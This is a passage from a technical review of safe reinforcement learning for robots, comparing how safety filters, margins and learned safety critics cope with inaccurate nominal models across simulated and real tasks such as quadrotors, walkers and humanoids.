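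Zhou and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor. In the first nominal model, the cart was 50% too heavy, and the pole was 20% too short and had half its true mass. The quadrotor model had a mass 20% too low and left out wind. The constraint limited a combination of position and speed, and a run counted as safe only if it met the constraint at every step of every training episode.

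| Safety method | Safe runs, cart and pole | Safe runs, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% |
| Filter with learned residual, no margin | 19% | 0% |
| Filter with learned residual and adaptive margin | 100% | 98% |

Learning the residual still left small violations. On the cart, the barrier's lowest value averaged −0.013 without a margin and 0.042 with one. For a cart at rest, these values correspond to positions 1.6 centimetres beyond the 2.5-metre limit and 5.3 centimetres short of it. The filter failed in most runs without the small margin and in none with it. For both tasks, Zhou and colleagues compare rewards only between versions without the filter, so the reward lost to the margin is unknown.

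### The value of a coarse nominal model

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an inaccurate nominal model is still useful when a program can learn the dynamics from data. Its predictive filter, X-MPSC, uses five neural networks that learn the robot's motion from the same data. For every proposed action, each network predicts a tube of possible paths, and the filter accepts the action only if all five tubes satisfy the constraints and end in a region it considers safe. In one version of the filter, the networks learned the whole motion, and in the other, they corrected a nominal model whose parameters were 20% off.

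The four simulated tasks used a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-joint arm and a drone. The networks started with 8,000 measurements from a simple, safe controller, less than three minutes of motion at 50 steps per second. Even without the coarse nominal model, X-MPSC generally had far fewer violations than the five other safe learning methods tested. Adding that model reduced violations by roughly another factor of ten, without lowering the reward. Violations fell to zero on the pendulum and nearly to zero on the drone, but not on the other two tasks.

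The cart with a pole remained difficult because it is unstable from the start. As the agent explores, it quickly reaches states from which the controller cannot yet recover, but it has to visit those states to collect data there.

The coarse model also raised the reward on the drone, the arm and, most clearly, the pendulum. Gronauer and colleagues attribute this to more accurate predicted paths. Both versions had the same kind of filter, so the comparison is good evidence that a more accurate model can improve safety and performance together. Gronauer and colleagues tried only one size of error, so the comparison does not show how accurate the nominal model has to be.

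Other settings in the same study traded reward for safety. The agent can explore further as the region at the end of the filter's plans grows. On the pendulum, slower growth led to fewer violations but less reward. Using more networks also reduced violations, but Gronauer and colleagues warn that this makes the filter more conservative, because one network's poor prediction is enough to block an action.

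### A filter that avoids uncertain states

A filter can also treat uncertainty as a hazard. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, whose filter keeps the robot away from failures and from states and actions where its learned model is unreliable. The model consists of seven neural networks, and disagreement between them indicates uncertainty. A state and action count as certain if the disagreement is below a chosen threshold.

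Reinforcement learning trains the filter entirely inside this model. The filter earns a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain, and a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ when it leaves that region. Its return after $T$ good steps is therefore

$$\frac{1-2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is −100 for an immediate failure, about 0 for a failure after 69 steps and close to 100 if the robot never fails. In each state, the filter divides the possible actions into a permitted side and a forbidden side. For a cart whose force ranges from −1 to 1, it might permit only rightward pushes of at least 0.5. A further penalty discourages unnecessary restrictions.

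The robot then practises its task with the filter active and collects new data. These data improve the model, which enlarges the region where model uncertainty is low, and the program trains a new, less restrictive filter.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal at 4.1 on a track that ended at 4.8. In the second, a two-legged walker had to move forward without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than every other method, and at most one failure per run on the cart task. It had the highest return of the safe methods on the cart task and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian, which has no filter, on the walker task. A model-based method with no protection had a higher return on both tasks.

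Some of this gap in return comes from excess caution. In a check of five successive models from one run on the cart task, every state and action in the certain region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. The model was that accurate over a considerably larger region, so the filter kept the cart out of places that the model predicted accurately. When Eisele and colleagues removed the penalty for forbidding too much, the return fell on both the cart and walker tasks. The cart's filter still worked well, but failures increased on the walker.

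The failure counts leave out the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needs to train its first filter. Collecting these data took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, a hundred times as many as the walker took in each later round of safe learning. A stabilising controller ran without any safety constraints, and random actions replaced every second one of its commands. The random actions were included to cover the range of actions, because this coverage matters a great deal.

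### Margins that failed on trained policies

Kushwaha and Biron provide the strongest evidence that a margin can fit its data and still fail. They study Koopman models, which describe nonlinear motion with linear equations by adding extra variables. Besides positions and speeds, the model tracks functions of them, all in one long vector $z$:

$$z_{t+1} \approx A z_t + B u_t$$

The method fits the matrices $A$ and $B$ to recorded motion. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the control barrier function (CBF) filter is still a small quadratic program. A margin $\rho$ covers the remaining prediction error.

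The current version of the study replaces two earlier ones. Kushwaha and Biron audited their work, repeated every experiment and withdrew several claims, including that the filter reduced violations on a quadrotor tracking task by 96.8%. The benchmark had silently started some episodes outside the limit on the quadrotor's angle, and the path the quadrotor had to follow exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. They also withdrew a claim that the size of the margin predicts how well the filter works.

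The corrected study set each margin to cover 95% of the errors on data from a single collection policy. On new episodes of that policy, the margins covered 94% to 96% of the errors. The first two columns of figures show the coverage on policies trained with reinforcement learning. The last two come from models fitted to data with much more random variation in the actions.

| Task | Median, little variation | Lowest, little variation | Median, more variation | Lowest, more variation |
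|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in a plane, hovering | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| Quadrotor in a plane, tracking | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, tracking | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Two-legged walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 18% | 0% | 53% | 2% |

Coverage fell as a policy's actions moved further from those of the policy that collected the data. The rank correlation between coverage and this distance was −0.90 for hovering in a plane and −0.80 for hovering in 3D.

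This happened because the collection policy chose each action from the state, and the program added only a little random noise. On the quadrotors, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for the actions as a whole. Only about 3% of the variance in the actions was therefore independent of the state, which was too little to separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state that led to it.

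A model can fit the collected data perfectly and still be badly wrong about a new action. Suppose a one-dimensional robot moves according to $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, and the collection policy always chooses $u_t = -0.5\,x_t$, so the position halves at every step. A model of the form $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t$ fits these data perfectly whenever $a - 0.5\,b = 0.5$. This holds for the true values $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, but also for $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.2$. Ridge regression, the fitting method of Kushwaha and Biron, penalizes large coefficients, so it would give values very close to the second pair. If a new policy then applies $u = 1$ at $x = 0$, the robot moves to 1, but the model predicts a move in the opposite direction, to −0.2.

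The quadrotor's wrong motor gains, including the one with the wrong sign, arose in this way. The margin's coverage still stayed close to its target near the collection policy, so a test on held-out data from that policy would not have revealed the problem.

### More varied actions or a wider margin

Kushwaha and Biron tried several repairs on the two hovering tasks. The most effective was raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.3, known in control engineering as stronger excitation. Errors in the motor gains fell to 0.1% on the planar task and to between −25% and +12% on the 3D task. For the policies furthest from the collection policy, coverage rose from at most 4% to 18–96% on the planar task and from 17–52% to 83–98% on the 3D task. The margins also shrank on the planar task, so the repair reduced both the risk and the performance lost to caution there.

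They also tried keeping the bad model and recalculating the margin from the model's errors under a new policy. This restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. The one-dimensional robot shows why. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.2$, the prediction is wrong by 1.2 times the difference between the new action and the one the collection policy would have taken. If that difference can reach 0.5, the margin must be 0.6. With the correct gain, the margin could be zero. A wider margin covers the error, but the model still predicts the action's effect with the wrong sign.

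Fitting the model to the new policy's data also worked, with 96% coverage on that policy's held-out episodes. But the policy changes throughout training, so a program would have to keep refitting the model.

Strong excitation is also risky because random actions sometimes make a robot lose control. In one episode, the quadrotor turned so far that its heading jumped from one end of the angle scale to the other. In the data, this looked like a turn of 6.15 radians in one step. That data point distorted the whole fit until Kushwaha and Biron changed how the program represents angles.

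In *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, Zhao, He and Liu (2022) choose the data deliberately instead of relying on noise. They divide the state space into a grid and search at each grid point for an action that makes the robot start moving away from danger fast enough. The model learns from the results of these actions. They prove that, with a fine enough grid, the filter can in every state find an action that passes its test with high probability, and they report almost no violations in simulation. To avoid a collision, a filter mainly needs accurate predictions for evasive actions, which a data-collection policy that avoids danger may never take. However, the designer must be able to test actions from every grid point, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

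For the walker and the HalfCheetah, stronger excitation still left coverage well below 95%. Kushwaha and Biron suspect that their Koopman models cannot describe feet hitting the ground. They used the adaptive rule to adjust the margins during training for both robots. When they kept the margins fixed at their original values instead, the share of steps that broke the speed limit rose from 2.4% to 31.9% on the walker and from 0.0% to 72.3% on the HalfCheetah.

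### Errors towards the boundary

Coverage is a stricter test than safety requires, because only error that changes the barrier matters. For example, error in a quadrotor's predicted sideways speed does not affect a filter that keeps it above a minimum height. If the barrier is $h = c^\top z + d$ and the prediction error is $r$, the error projected onto the constraint is $c^\top r$. This projected error is harmful only when negative, because the robot is then closer to the boundary than the model predicted.

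Even a large harmful error may do no damage if the robot is far from the limit. Let the surplus $s$ be the amount by which the chosen action exceeds what the filter requires, margin included. Kushwaha and Biron show that the real robot meets the barrier condition exactly when

$$c^\top r \ge -(\rho + s)$$

Suppose the barrier is a quadrotor's height above its lower limit, the margin is 5 centimetres and the model predicts the next height 20 centimetres too high. The quadrotor still meets the condition if the surplus is 40 centimetres, but violates it if the surplus is 10. Kushwaha and Biron call a step near-active when the surplus is smaller than the margin, and the margin needs to cover almost every error only at those steps.

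The table gives their results for policies trained with the filter and the better models. Coverage here counts only harmful errors on near-active steps.

| Task | Near-active steps | Coverage on those steps | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 0.2% | 92% | 0.07% |
| Quadrotor in a plane, tracking | 2.8% | 96% | 0.10% |
| Two-legged walker | 68.7% | 97% | 1.91% |
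| HalfCheetah | 99.0% | 95% | 4.81% |

The walker's margin covered a larger share of the harmful errors than the hovering quadrotor's, yet the walker broke the condition 27 times as often. A robot that earns its reward by running just below a speed limit depends on the margin at almost every step, while a quadrotor that hovers in the middle of its permitted space hardly uses it. (A robot can break the barrier condition without crossing the limit.)

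The same reasoning explains why an even more accurate model made little difference on the quadrotors. Kushwaha and Biron replaced the learned model in the filter with the benchmark's own equations, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, and kept the policies unchanged. The results were nearly identical under normal conditions and in most tests with altered dynamics. The clearest exception was a 3D quadrotor hovering with 5% less mass than the model assumed. It broke a protected constraint in 26% of episodes with the learned model and in 4% with the benchmark's equations.

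With 5% more mass, the 3D quadrotor fell below its minimum height in every episode with either model. Its thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the available correction. The benchmark's equations were exact only for the original mass, so the test does not show how a filter based on the new mass would have performed.

### The authority ratio

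A margin is useful only if the robot's motors can provide the correction it demands. Kushwaha and Biron therefore divide the actuation authority, the largest change in the barrier that the actions can cause in one step, by the margin:

$$\text{authority ratio} = \frac{\text{actuation authority}}{\rho}$$

At a ratio of 2, the margin takes up half of what the motors can do in one step. Below 1, the margin exceeds what the motors can do, so the filter cannot meet its condition unless the robot's current motion already helps. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning.

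Recalculating the margins for the badly fitted quadrotor models reduced the ratio for the height constraints to 0.71 in one case and 1.9 in another. In the one-dimensional example, the model's wrong gain of −0.2 gives an authority of 0.2 if actions range from −1 to 1. With a margin of 0.6, the ratio is 0.33, so the filter appears to have too little authority, although the real robot can move five times as far in one step as the model predicts.

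The warning level is only a rule of thumb. Kushwaha and Biron tested it on two navigation tasks in which the barriers covered every constraint. In one, a robot circled inside a square and never left it in the test episodes, even though its ratio of 1.38 triggered the warning. In the other, a robot ran along a corridor with a ratio of 0.91 and broke a constraint in 26% of episodes. Margins up to eight times as wide did not help. To avoid a wall, this robot has to turn first and then push, but the filter looks only one step ahead. A filter with a longer horizon would help such a robot more than a better model or a wider margin.

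### The return lost to a certified margin

Because coverage on old data is weak evidence about a new policy, Kushwaha and Biron test the finished policy and filter together. They fix a list of margins in advance, from eight times the original size down to zero, and run 300 new episodes with each, starting with the widest. A margin passes if at most 8 of the 300 episodes are unsafe. A system with a true risk of 5% would average 15 unsafe episodes and pass less than 5% of the time. The test stops at the first margin that fails and keeps the last one that passed. The result requires no assumption about the model's accuracy, but it applies only to this policy under the test conditions.

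For the quadrotors, all 20 policies trained with soft actor-critic passed with a margin of zero and lost no return. A margin makes little difference when a policy rarely comes near its limits. However, the filter enforced only some of the constraints, and during 3D tracking the quadrotor broke other limits on speed and angle on 12.6% of steps.

On the walker and the HalfCheetah, the test approved only margins between one and four times the size used before. The results are averages over five policies each:

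| Robot | Unsafe episodes before | Unsafe episodes after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 80% | 0.1% | 2,546 | 318 |
| HalfCheetah | 28% | 0.1% | 2,710 | 1,878 |

The walker lost 88% of its return and the HalfCheetah 31%. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the safety of the certified policies largely to slow movement. The filter's condition directly slows the robot because it requires the robot to stay below the speed limit by an amount proportional to the margin. The distance the robot must keep from a wall is also proportional to the margin, so quadrupling the margin quadruples both.

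Soft actor-critic with a simple penalty for violations and no filter passed the same test in 8 of 10 runs on the two robots, with an average return of 2,716, so the speed limit itself did not require such a loss. The loss came from widening the margin of a filter with a poor model to make it safe, after the policy had learned to run with a narrower margin.

A wider margin did not always reduce the return. In another test, Kushwaha and Biron ran each quadrotor episode under either normal conditions or one of five disturbances, such as a delay or a 5% change in mass. On the two 3D tasks, the certified margins reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 19.3% to 1.0%, and the average return rose from 184 to 188 because fewer episodes failed.

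## Safety methods that depend less on the nominal model

The wrong motor gains in the Koopman study mattered because the filter used them to calculate every correction. A designer can avoid this dependence by removing the nominal model from the filter and learning from experience which actions are safe. Other methods start with a model and gradually shift control to a learned policy, or use the model only during training.

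### Two safety critics for a walking robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compares two filters that protect a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. One filter uses a nominal simulator and the other does not. Both rely on a safety critic, a neural network that estimates whether the robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a failure such as a fall. The critic is trained on simulated runs, where a state is labeled unsafe if a failure followed within $H$ steps.

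Let $h$ be the critic's value, which is higher for safer states, and let $h_{\min}$ be the lowest acceptable value. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall towards $h_{\min}$, as a discrete barrier condition does. The state-only critic needs the nominal simulator $\hat f$ to predict the next state:

$$h\big(\hat f(x_t,u)\big) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) + \eta\,h_{\min}$$

The state-action critic $q(s,u)$ estimates directly how safe the robot will be after taking action $u$ in state $s$:

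$$q(s_t,u) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,q(s_{t-1},u_{t-1}) + \eta\,h_{\min}$$

The right side uses the previous step's estimate because that estimate describes the current state. Ju and colleagues set both $\eta$ and $h_{\min}$ to 0.5, so if the value is 1 now, it must be at least 0.75 at the next step.

Either filter replaces the left side with a straight-line approximation around the proposed action. If the proposed action falls short of the condition by $\delta$, the correction is

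$$u = u_{\text{prop}} + \frac{\delta}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\;a$$

where the gradient $a$ is the direction in which changing the action raises the predicted safety fastest. The filter uses five critics, $\sigma$ is their disagreement, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Disagreement makes the correction smaller, the opposite of a margin that widens with uncertainty. To compensate, the filter bases its safety estimate on the more pessimistic critics.

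With the state-only critic, both $\delta$ and $a$ depend on the nominal simulator. An error in $\delta$ makes the filter intervene too often or too rarely, and an error in $a$ can make the correction point in the wrong direction. Suppose the simulator models flat ground and predicts that pushing harder with one leg raises the safety value by 0.2 per unit of action. To make up a shortfall of 0.1, the filter adds 0.5 to the action. If the real ground is uneven and the push lowers the value by 0.1 per unit, the correction reduces the value by 0.05, and a stronger correction would reduce it further.

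Ju and colleagues recorded a case in which the safety filter changed a robot's actions on uneven ground when no change was needed. The nominal simulator predicted that the safety value would drop to about 0.5, but the value of the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1. They warn that model mismatch can also reverse a correction, but do not report how often this happened.

They compared the critics on flat and uneven ground, with five training runs each. One test added large random errors to the policy's actions, and the other suddenly changed the speeds and positions of the robot's joints and the speed of its body. The state-action critic had a clearly higher success rate and return under the sudden changes. Under action noise, it did only slightly better when the noise was rare, and worse when the noise was frequent.

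Ju and colleagues attribute the reversal to the state-action critic taking the action as an input, which makes it sensitive to large action errors. Action noise also leaves the physics unchanged, so the nominal simulator still predicts well on flat ground, while the state-action critic must evaluate actions unlike most of those in its training data.

The state-action critic also learned from simulated runs, with domain randomisation, so training still depends on the nominal model even though the filter no longer uses it. Ju and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and suggest retraining the critic on data from a real robot.

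### Filters trained by reinforcement learning

Yin and colleagues, whose predictive filter failed on a cart-pole system, also trained a filter that needs no dynamics model. It still solves a quadratic program, but reinforcement learning sets the constraint coefficients, which a designer would normally calculate from the model. The reward penalises violations and changes to the proposed action, with a bonus for leaving the action almost unchanged.

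The table compares the two filters on the cart. Deviation is the sum of squared differences between the proposed and executed actions, and violations are given as a share of all steps over 100 episodes.

| Task | Noise | Violations, model-based | Deviation, model-based | Violations, learned | Deviation, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0 | 0% | 0.00007 | 0% | 0.07 |
| Hold still | 1 | 0% | 0.002 | 0% | 0.15 |
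| Hold still | 5 | 0% | 175 | 0% | 164 |
| Hold still | 8 | no solution | no solution | 0% | 403 |
| Follow a path | 0 | 0% | 0.00008 | 0% | 0.007 |
| Follow a path | 1 | 0% | 0.0009 | 0% | 0.03 |
| Follow a path | 5 | 68% | 693 | 0% | 189 |
| Follow a path | 8 | no solution | no solution | 0% | 767 |

At low noise, the proposed actions were already safe, and the model-based filter changed them less than the learned filter did. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since a deviation of 0.07 over 300 steps is tiny when commands range from −10 to 10. At high noise, the learned filter was safer and changed the actions less.

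The order reversed when Yin and colleagues tested both filters on four connected water tanks, for which the linear model was exact. Neither filter allowed a violation, but the accurate model allowed the model-based filter to make smaller corrections. With a noisy controller, its deviation was 3.96 at medium noise and 9.26 at high noise, compared with 15.47 and 25.27 for the learned filter.

The learned filter had an advantage in the cart comparison because it trained on the cart's true nonlinear motion, while the model-based filter had only a linear approximation. Learning alone did not prevent violations, however, since an ordinary neural network trained with the same reward broke a constraint on 7% to 10% of steps when the cart had to hold still at the two highest noise levels.

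Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, isolate the effect of a missing physical limit. Their simplest robot moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although its reward is highest at 2 units. It can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 unit per second squared. Their filter learns a safety value $Q$, the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot does its best to avoid harm afterwards:

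$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

Here, $h(s)$ is the harm in the current state, positive only if the robot is outside its limits, and $s'$ is the next state. An action is acceptable if $Q$ is zero or less. A second network learns to output an acceptable action close to the proposed one. If no action is acceptable, it tends to output the action with the least predicted harm.

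Zhang and colleagues trained policies with this filter and with two kinds of barrier function. One kind accounts for the acceleration limit, while the other assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. The results are for starting states from which the robot can stay safe:

| Filter | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact barrier | −219.4 | 100% |
| Learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
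| Barrier without acceleration limit, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Barrier without acceleration limit, $\alpha = 3$ | −187.5 | 0% |

The best possible controller also earned −219.4, so the exact barrier barely lowered the return. When a barrier leaves out the acceleration limit, caution can compensate for the inaccuracy. Half a unit from the edge, $\alpha = 3$ permits a speed of 1.5, from which the robot needs 1.1 units to stop. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it may move at only 0.25 and can stop within 0.03 units, but this caution lowers its return. The learned filter avoided nearly all of this loss without a model.

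The approach also worked on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. Without a filter, 80.4% of episodes were safe and the average return was 2,428. With the learned filter, 99.95% were safe and the average return was 2,365. A barrier that treated the robot as a point following speed commands reached the same safety with a return of 2,182, or 99.71% safety with a return of 2,362. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the simplified model, because the learned filter was used while its policy trained and the barrier was added only after training.

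When Zhang and colleagues pushed the humanoid at the start of each episode, the learned filter kept 85.5% of episodes safe, compared with 84.5% for the most cautious barrier. Each was tested on about 4,100 episodes, so chance could explain the difference. The learned filter's return was lower, 80 compared with 116, because the robot often gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area.

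Learned filters are most attractive for robots whose motion is hard to describe with equations. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested their filter on a real soft robotic limb.

### Shifting control to a learned policy

Before a learned filter has any data, it cannot protect the robot. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, therefore begin with a model and reduce its influence as data accumulate. Their 2024 method, RL-AR, runs two agents side by side. One uses model predictive control with an estimated model and safety constraints, and the other learns by soft actor-critic. The system executes a weighted average of their actions:

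$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{model}} + \big(1-\beta(s)\big)\,a_{\text{learned}}$$

The weight $\beta$ starts at 0.999 or more in every state. A neural network then adjusts it to maximise the estimated return. Frequently visited states influence these updates the most, so in unfamiliar states $\beta$ tends to stay high and the model-based agent keeps control.

Tian and colleagues simulated four tasks: two versions of blood glucose control, a chemical reactor, and a cart with a pole. In the first 100 training episodes, neither RL-AR nor the model-based agent alone failed, while soft actor-critic alone failed in 19 to 99 episodes, depending on the task. After training, RL-AR had a higher return than the model-based agent on all four tasks. On the simpler glucose task, its return was −1.37, compared with −1.51 for soft actor-critic and −4.55 for the model-based agent.

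RL-AR reportedly stayed safe even when parameters were more than 60% off, but in the simpler glucose task the effects of these errors partly cancelled. Three parameters determine the effect of insulin, and their true values were all below the estimates, by 67% for how strongly it acts, 65% for how fast its effect fades and 29% for how fast the body clears it. Weaker action reduces the total effect of a dose, while slower fading and clearance increase it. Together, the errors made the true total effect only about a third larger than the model predicted, although it was spread over a longer time.

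A further test varied the true rates of fading and clearance. Failures occurred only when both rates were at most 3/8 of their assumed values. Insulin then acts for much longer than the model predicts, so the controller underestimates the effect of its own actions, as a filter does when its model underestimates the motor gain. In the most extreme cases, all of the first 100 episodes failed. Tian and colleagues attribute every failure to the model-based agent. RL-AR recovered after these failures because $\beta$ fell quickly once the learned agent had found better actions.

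RL-AR limits the model's influence on the final policy, so a wrong parameter need not lower return permanently. However, the weight $\beta$ depends on estimated return, and failures affect it only through a large penalty in the reward. Once $\beta$ approaches zero, no separate filter checks the learned agent's actions. Averaging two safe actions can also produce an unsafe one. If one agent steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average leads straight into it.

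### Training through a filter

A policy trained without a safety filter may depend on actions that the filter later blocks. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies for a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0, with a predictive safety filter. The filter corrected every action during training, and the reward fell with the square of each correction. Each episode started from a state for which the filter could find a safe plan.

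In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Ordinary training broke a constraint on 82.8% of steps, compared with 0.22% for training with the filter. The remaining violations occurred because the filter treated the constraints as soft so that it always had a solution. When the filter was active in the final test, policies trained with it earned up to 7.3% more reward than policies trained without it. They also learned in fewer simulated steps, although each step took five times as long to compute.

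Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies in a simulator and then flew each one five times on a real drone. The largest one-step model error was 0.127, six times the value in the first simulation. They treated the largest errors as outliers and gave the filter a margin of 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The filter's formal guarantee therefore did not cover every error they had measured.

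On the real drone, training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over ordinary training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger than in simulation because the greater mismatch made the filter more conservative, leaving more for the policy to adapt to. The flight path and the model also differed from those in simulation, so mismatch may not be the only reason. Training with the filter raised the return by only 1.5% over training with a penalty for violations and no filter, so most of the 20% gain could be achieved without filtering any training actions.

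Zhang and colleagues measured a larger benefit from training through the filter on a simulated car driving in circles. When its policy did not train through the learned filter, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%. Oh and colleagues found that the filter used in training does not have to be exact. In their task of driving to a goal, the learned filter led to nearly the same return as the one that simulated each action.

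In the simulated drone tests, all the policies broke constraints when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter. Even policies that had adapted to the conservative filter still depended on its nominal model for safety.

### Running without the filter

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL so that the policy can run without a safety filter after training. During training, a control barrier function filter corrects unsafe actions, and a reward term penalises the policy for proposing them. The filter's nominal model describes a simplified robot that follows speed commands exactly.

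Yang and colleagues tested each part of the method on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Success rates come from 1,000 random layouts without noise:

| Used in training | Filter active in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | yes | 99.0% |
| Filter and safety reward | no | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | no | 91.9% |
| Filter only | yes | 98.8% |
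| Filter only | no | 38.7% |
| Neither | no | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to rely on its corrections, so when the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy trained without one. Adding the safety reward prevented most of this loss, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Without noise, the combined method was not clearly better than the safety reward alone.

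Noise on the dynamics made a clearer difference. Yang and colleagues added a random speed error at each step, with a standard deviation of 20% of the maximum speed, in both training and testing. The combined method's success rate stayed at 99.0% with the filter. Without the filter, it fell from 92.7% to 91.7%, which could be due to chance. With the safety reward alone, the success rate fell from 91.9% to 87.6%.

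Such random errors partly cancel over many steps, unlike the error from a wrong top speed. The test therefore supports the claim that CBF-RL tolerates random disturbances, but it provides little evidence about how CBF-RL handles a systematic error in an assumed speed.

Yang and colleagues also ran CBF-RL without a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot avoided obstacles when its speed commands directed it straight at them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, whereas it caught its feet on them when using a policy trained without the barrier. They had trained the policies in a full physics simulator with varied parameters, so the simplified barrier model was not the only source of information about the robot's motion. The demonstrations show that the policy can transfer to a real robot, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

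### Failures as training data

Unlike a nominal model, which can predict a fall that has never happened, a safety critic has to learn from falls. As the policy improves and failures become rare, the critic would gradually forget what leads to a fall. To prevent this, Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them.

A method pretrained in an inaccurate simulator usually still has to learn from failures in the true system. Tian and colleagues pretrained three model-free methods in the estimated model and then moved them to the true system. The methods had fewer failures than without pretraining, but across the three methods and four tasks, only one combination of method and task had no failures.

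The examples must also cover the actions the filter will need. Zhang and colleagues sometimes let a backup policy, which tries only to minimise harm, control the robot during training. When they left this out, the share of safe episodes for the robot on a line fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across training runs. They suspect that the critic was then evaluating evasive actions unlike any in its data.

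New surroundings cause similar errors. Ju and colleagues' state-action critic, trained on flat ground, classified 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe when tested on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground. The exact figures need caution because the overall accuracies reported with them, 62% and 58%, are too low to be consistent with these error rates. On average, the critic warned of failures 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 steps ahead on uneven ground.

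Training on more failures can reduce such errors but cannot rule them out. Zhang and colleagues state that their filter has no formal safety guarantee. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) describes a way to check a learned filter after training. A program searches for states and actions that violate the safety conditions, retrains the critic on them, and repeats this until it finds no more. A separate verification step then uses tighter bounds to look for remaining violations.

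Yin and colleagues also offer a certificate for their learned filter. It requires solving an optimisation problem to find the worst next state over every state in a chosen safe set and every possible proposed action. If that next state is safe, the filter keeps the system safe indefinitely. The calculation predicts the next state as $Ax + Bu$, with known matrices $A$ and $B$. So although the filter runs without a nominal model, its certificate is valid only if this nominal model is correct.
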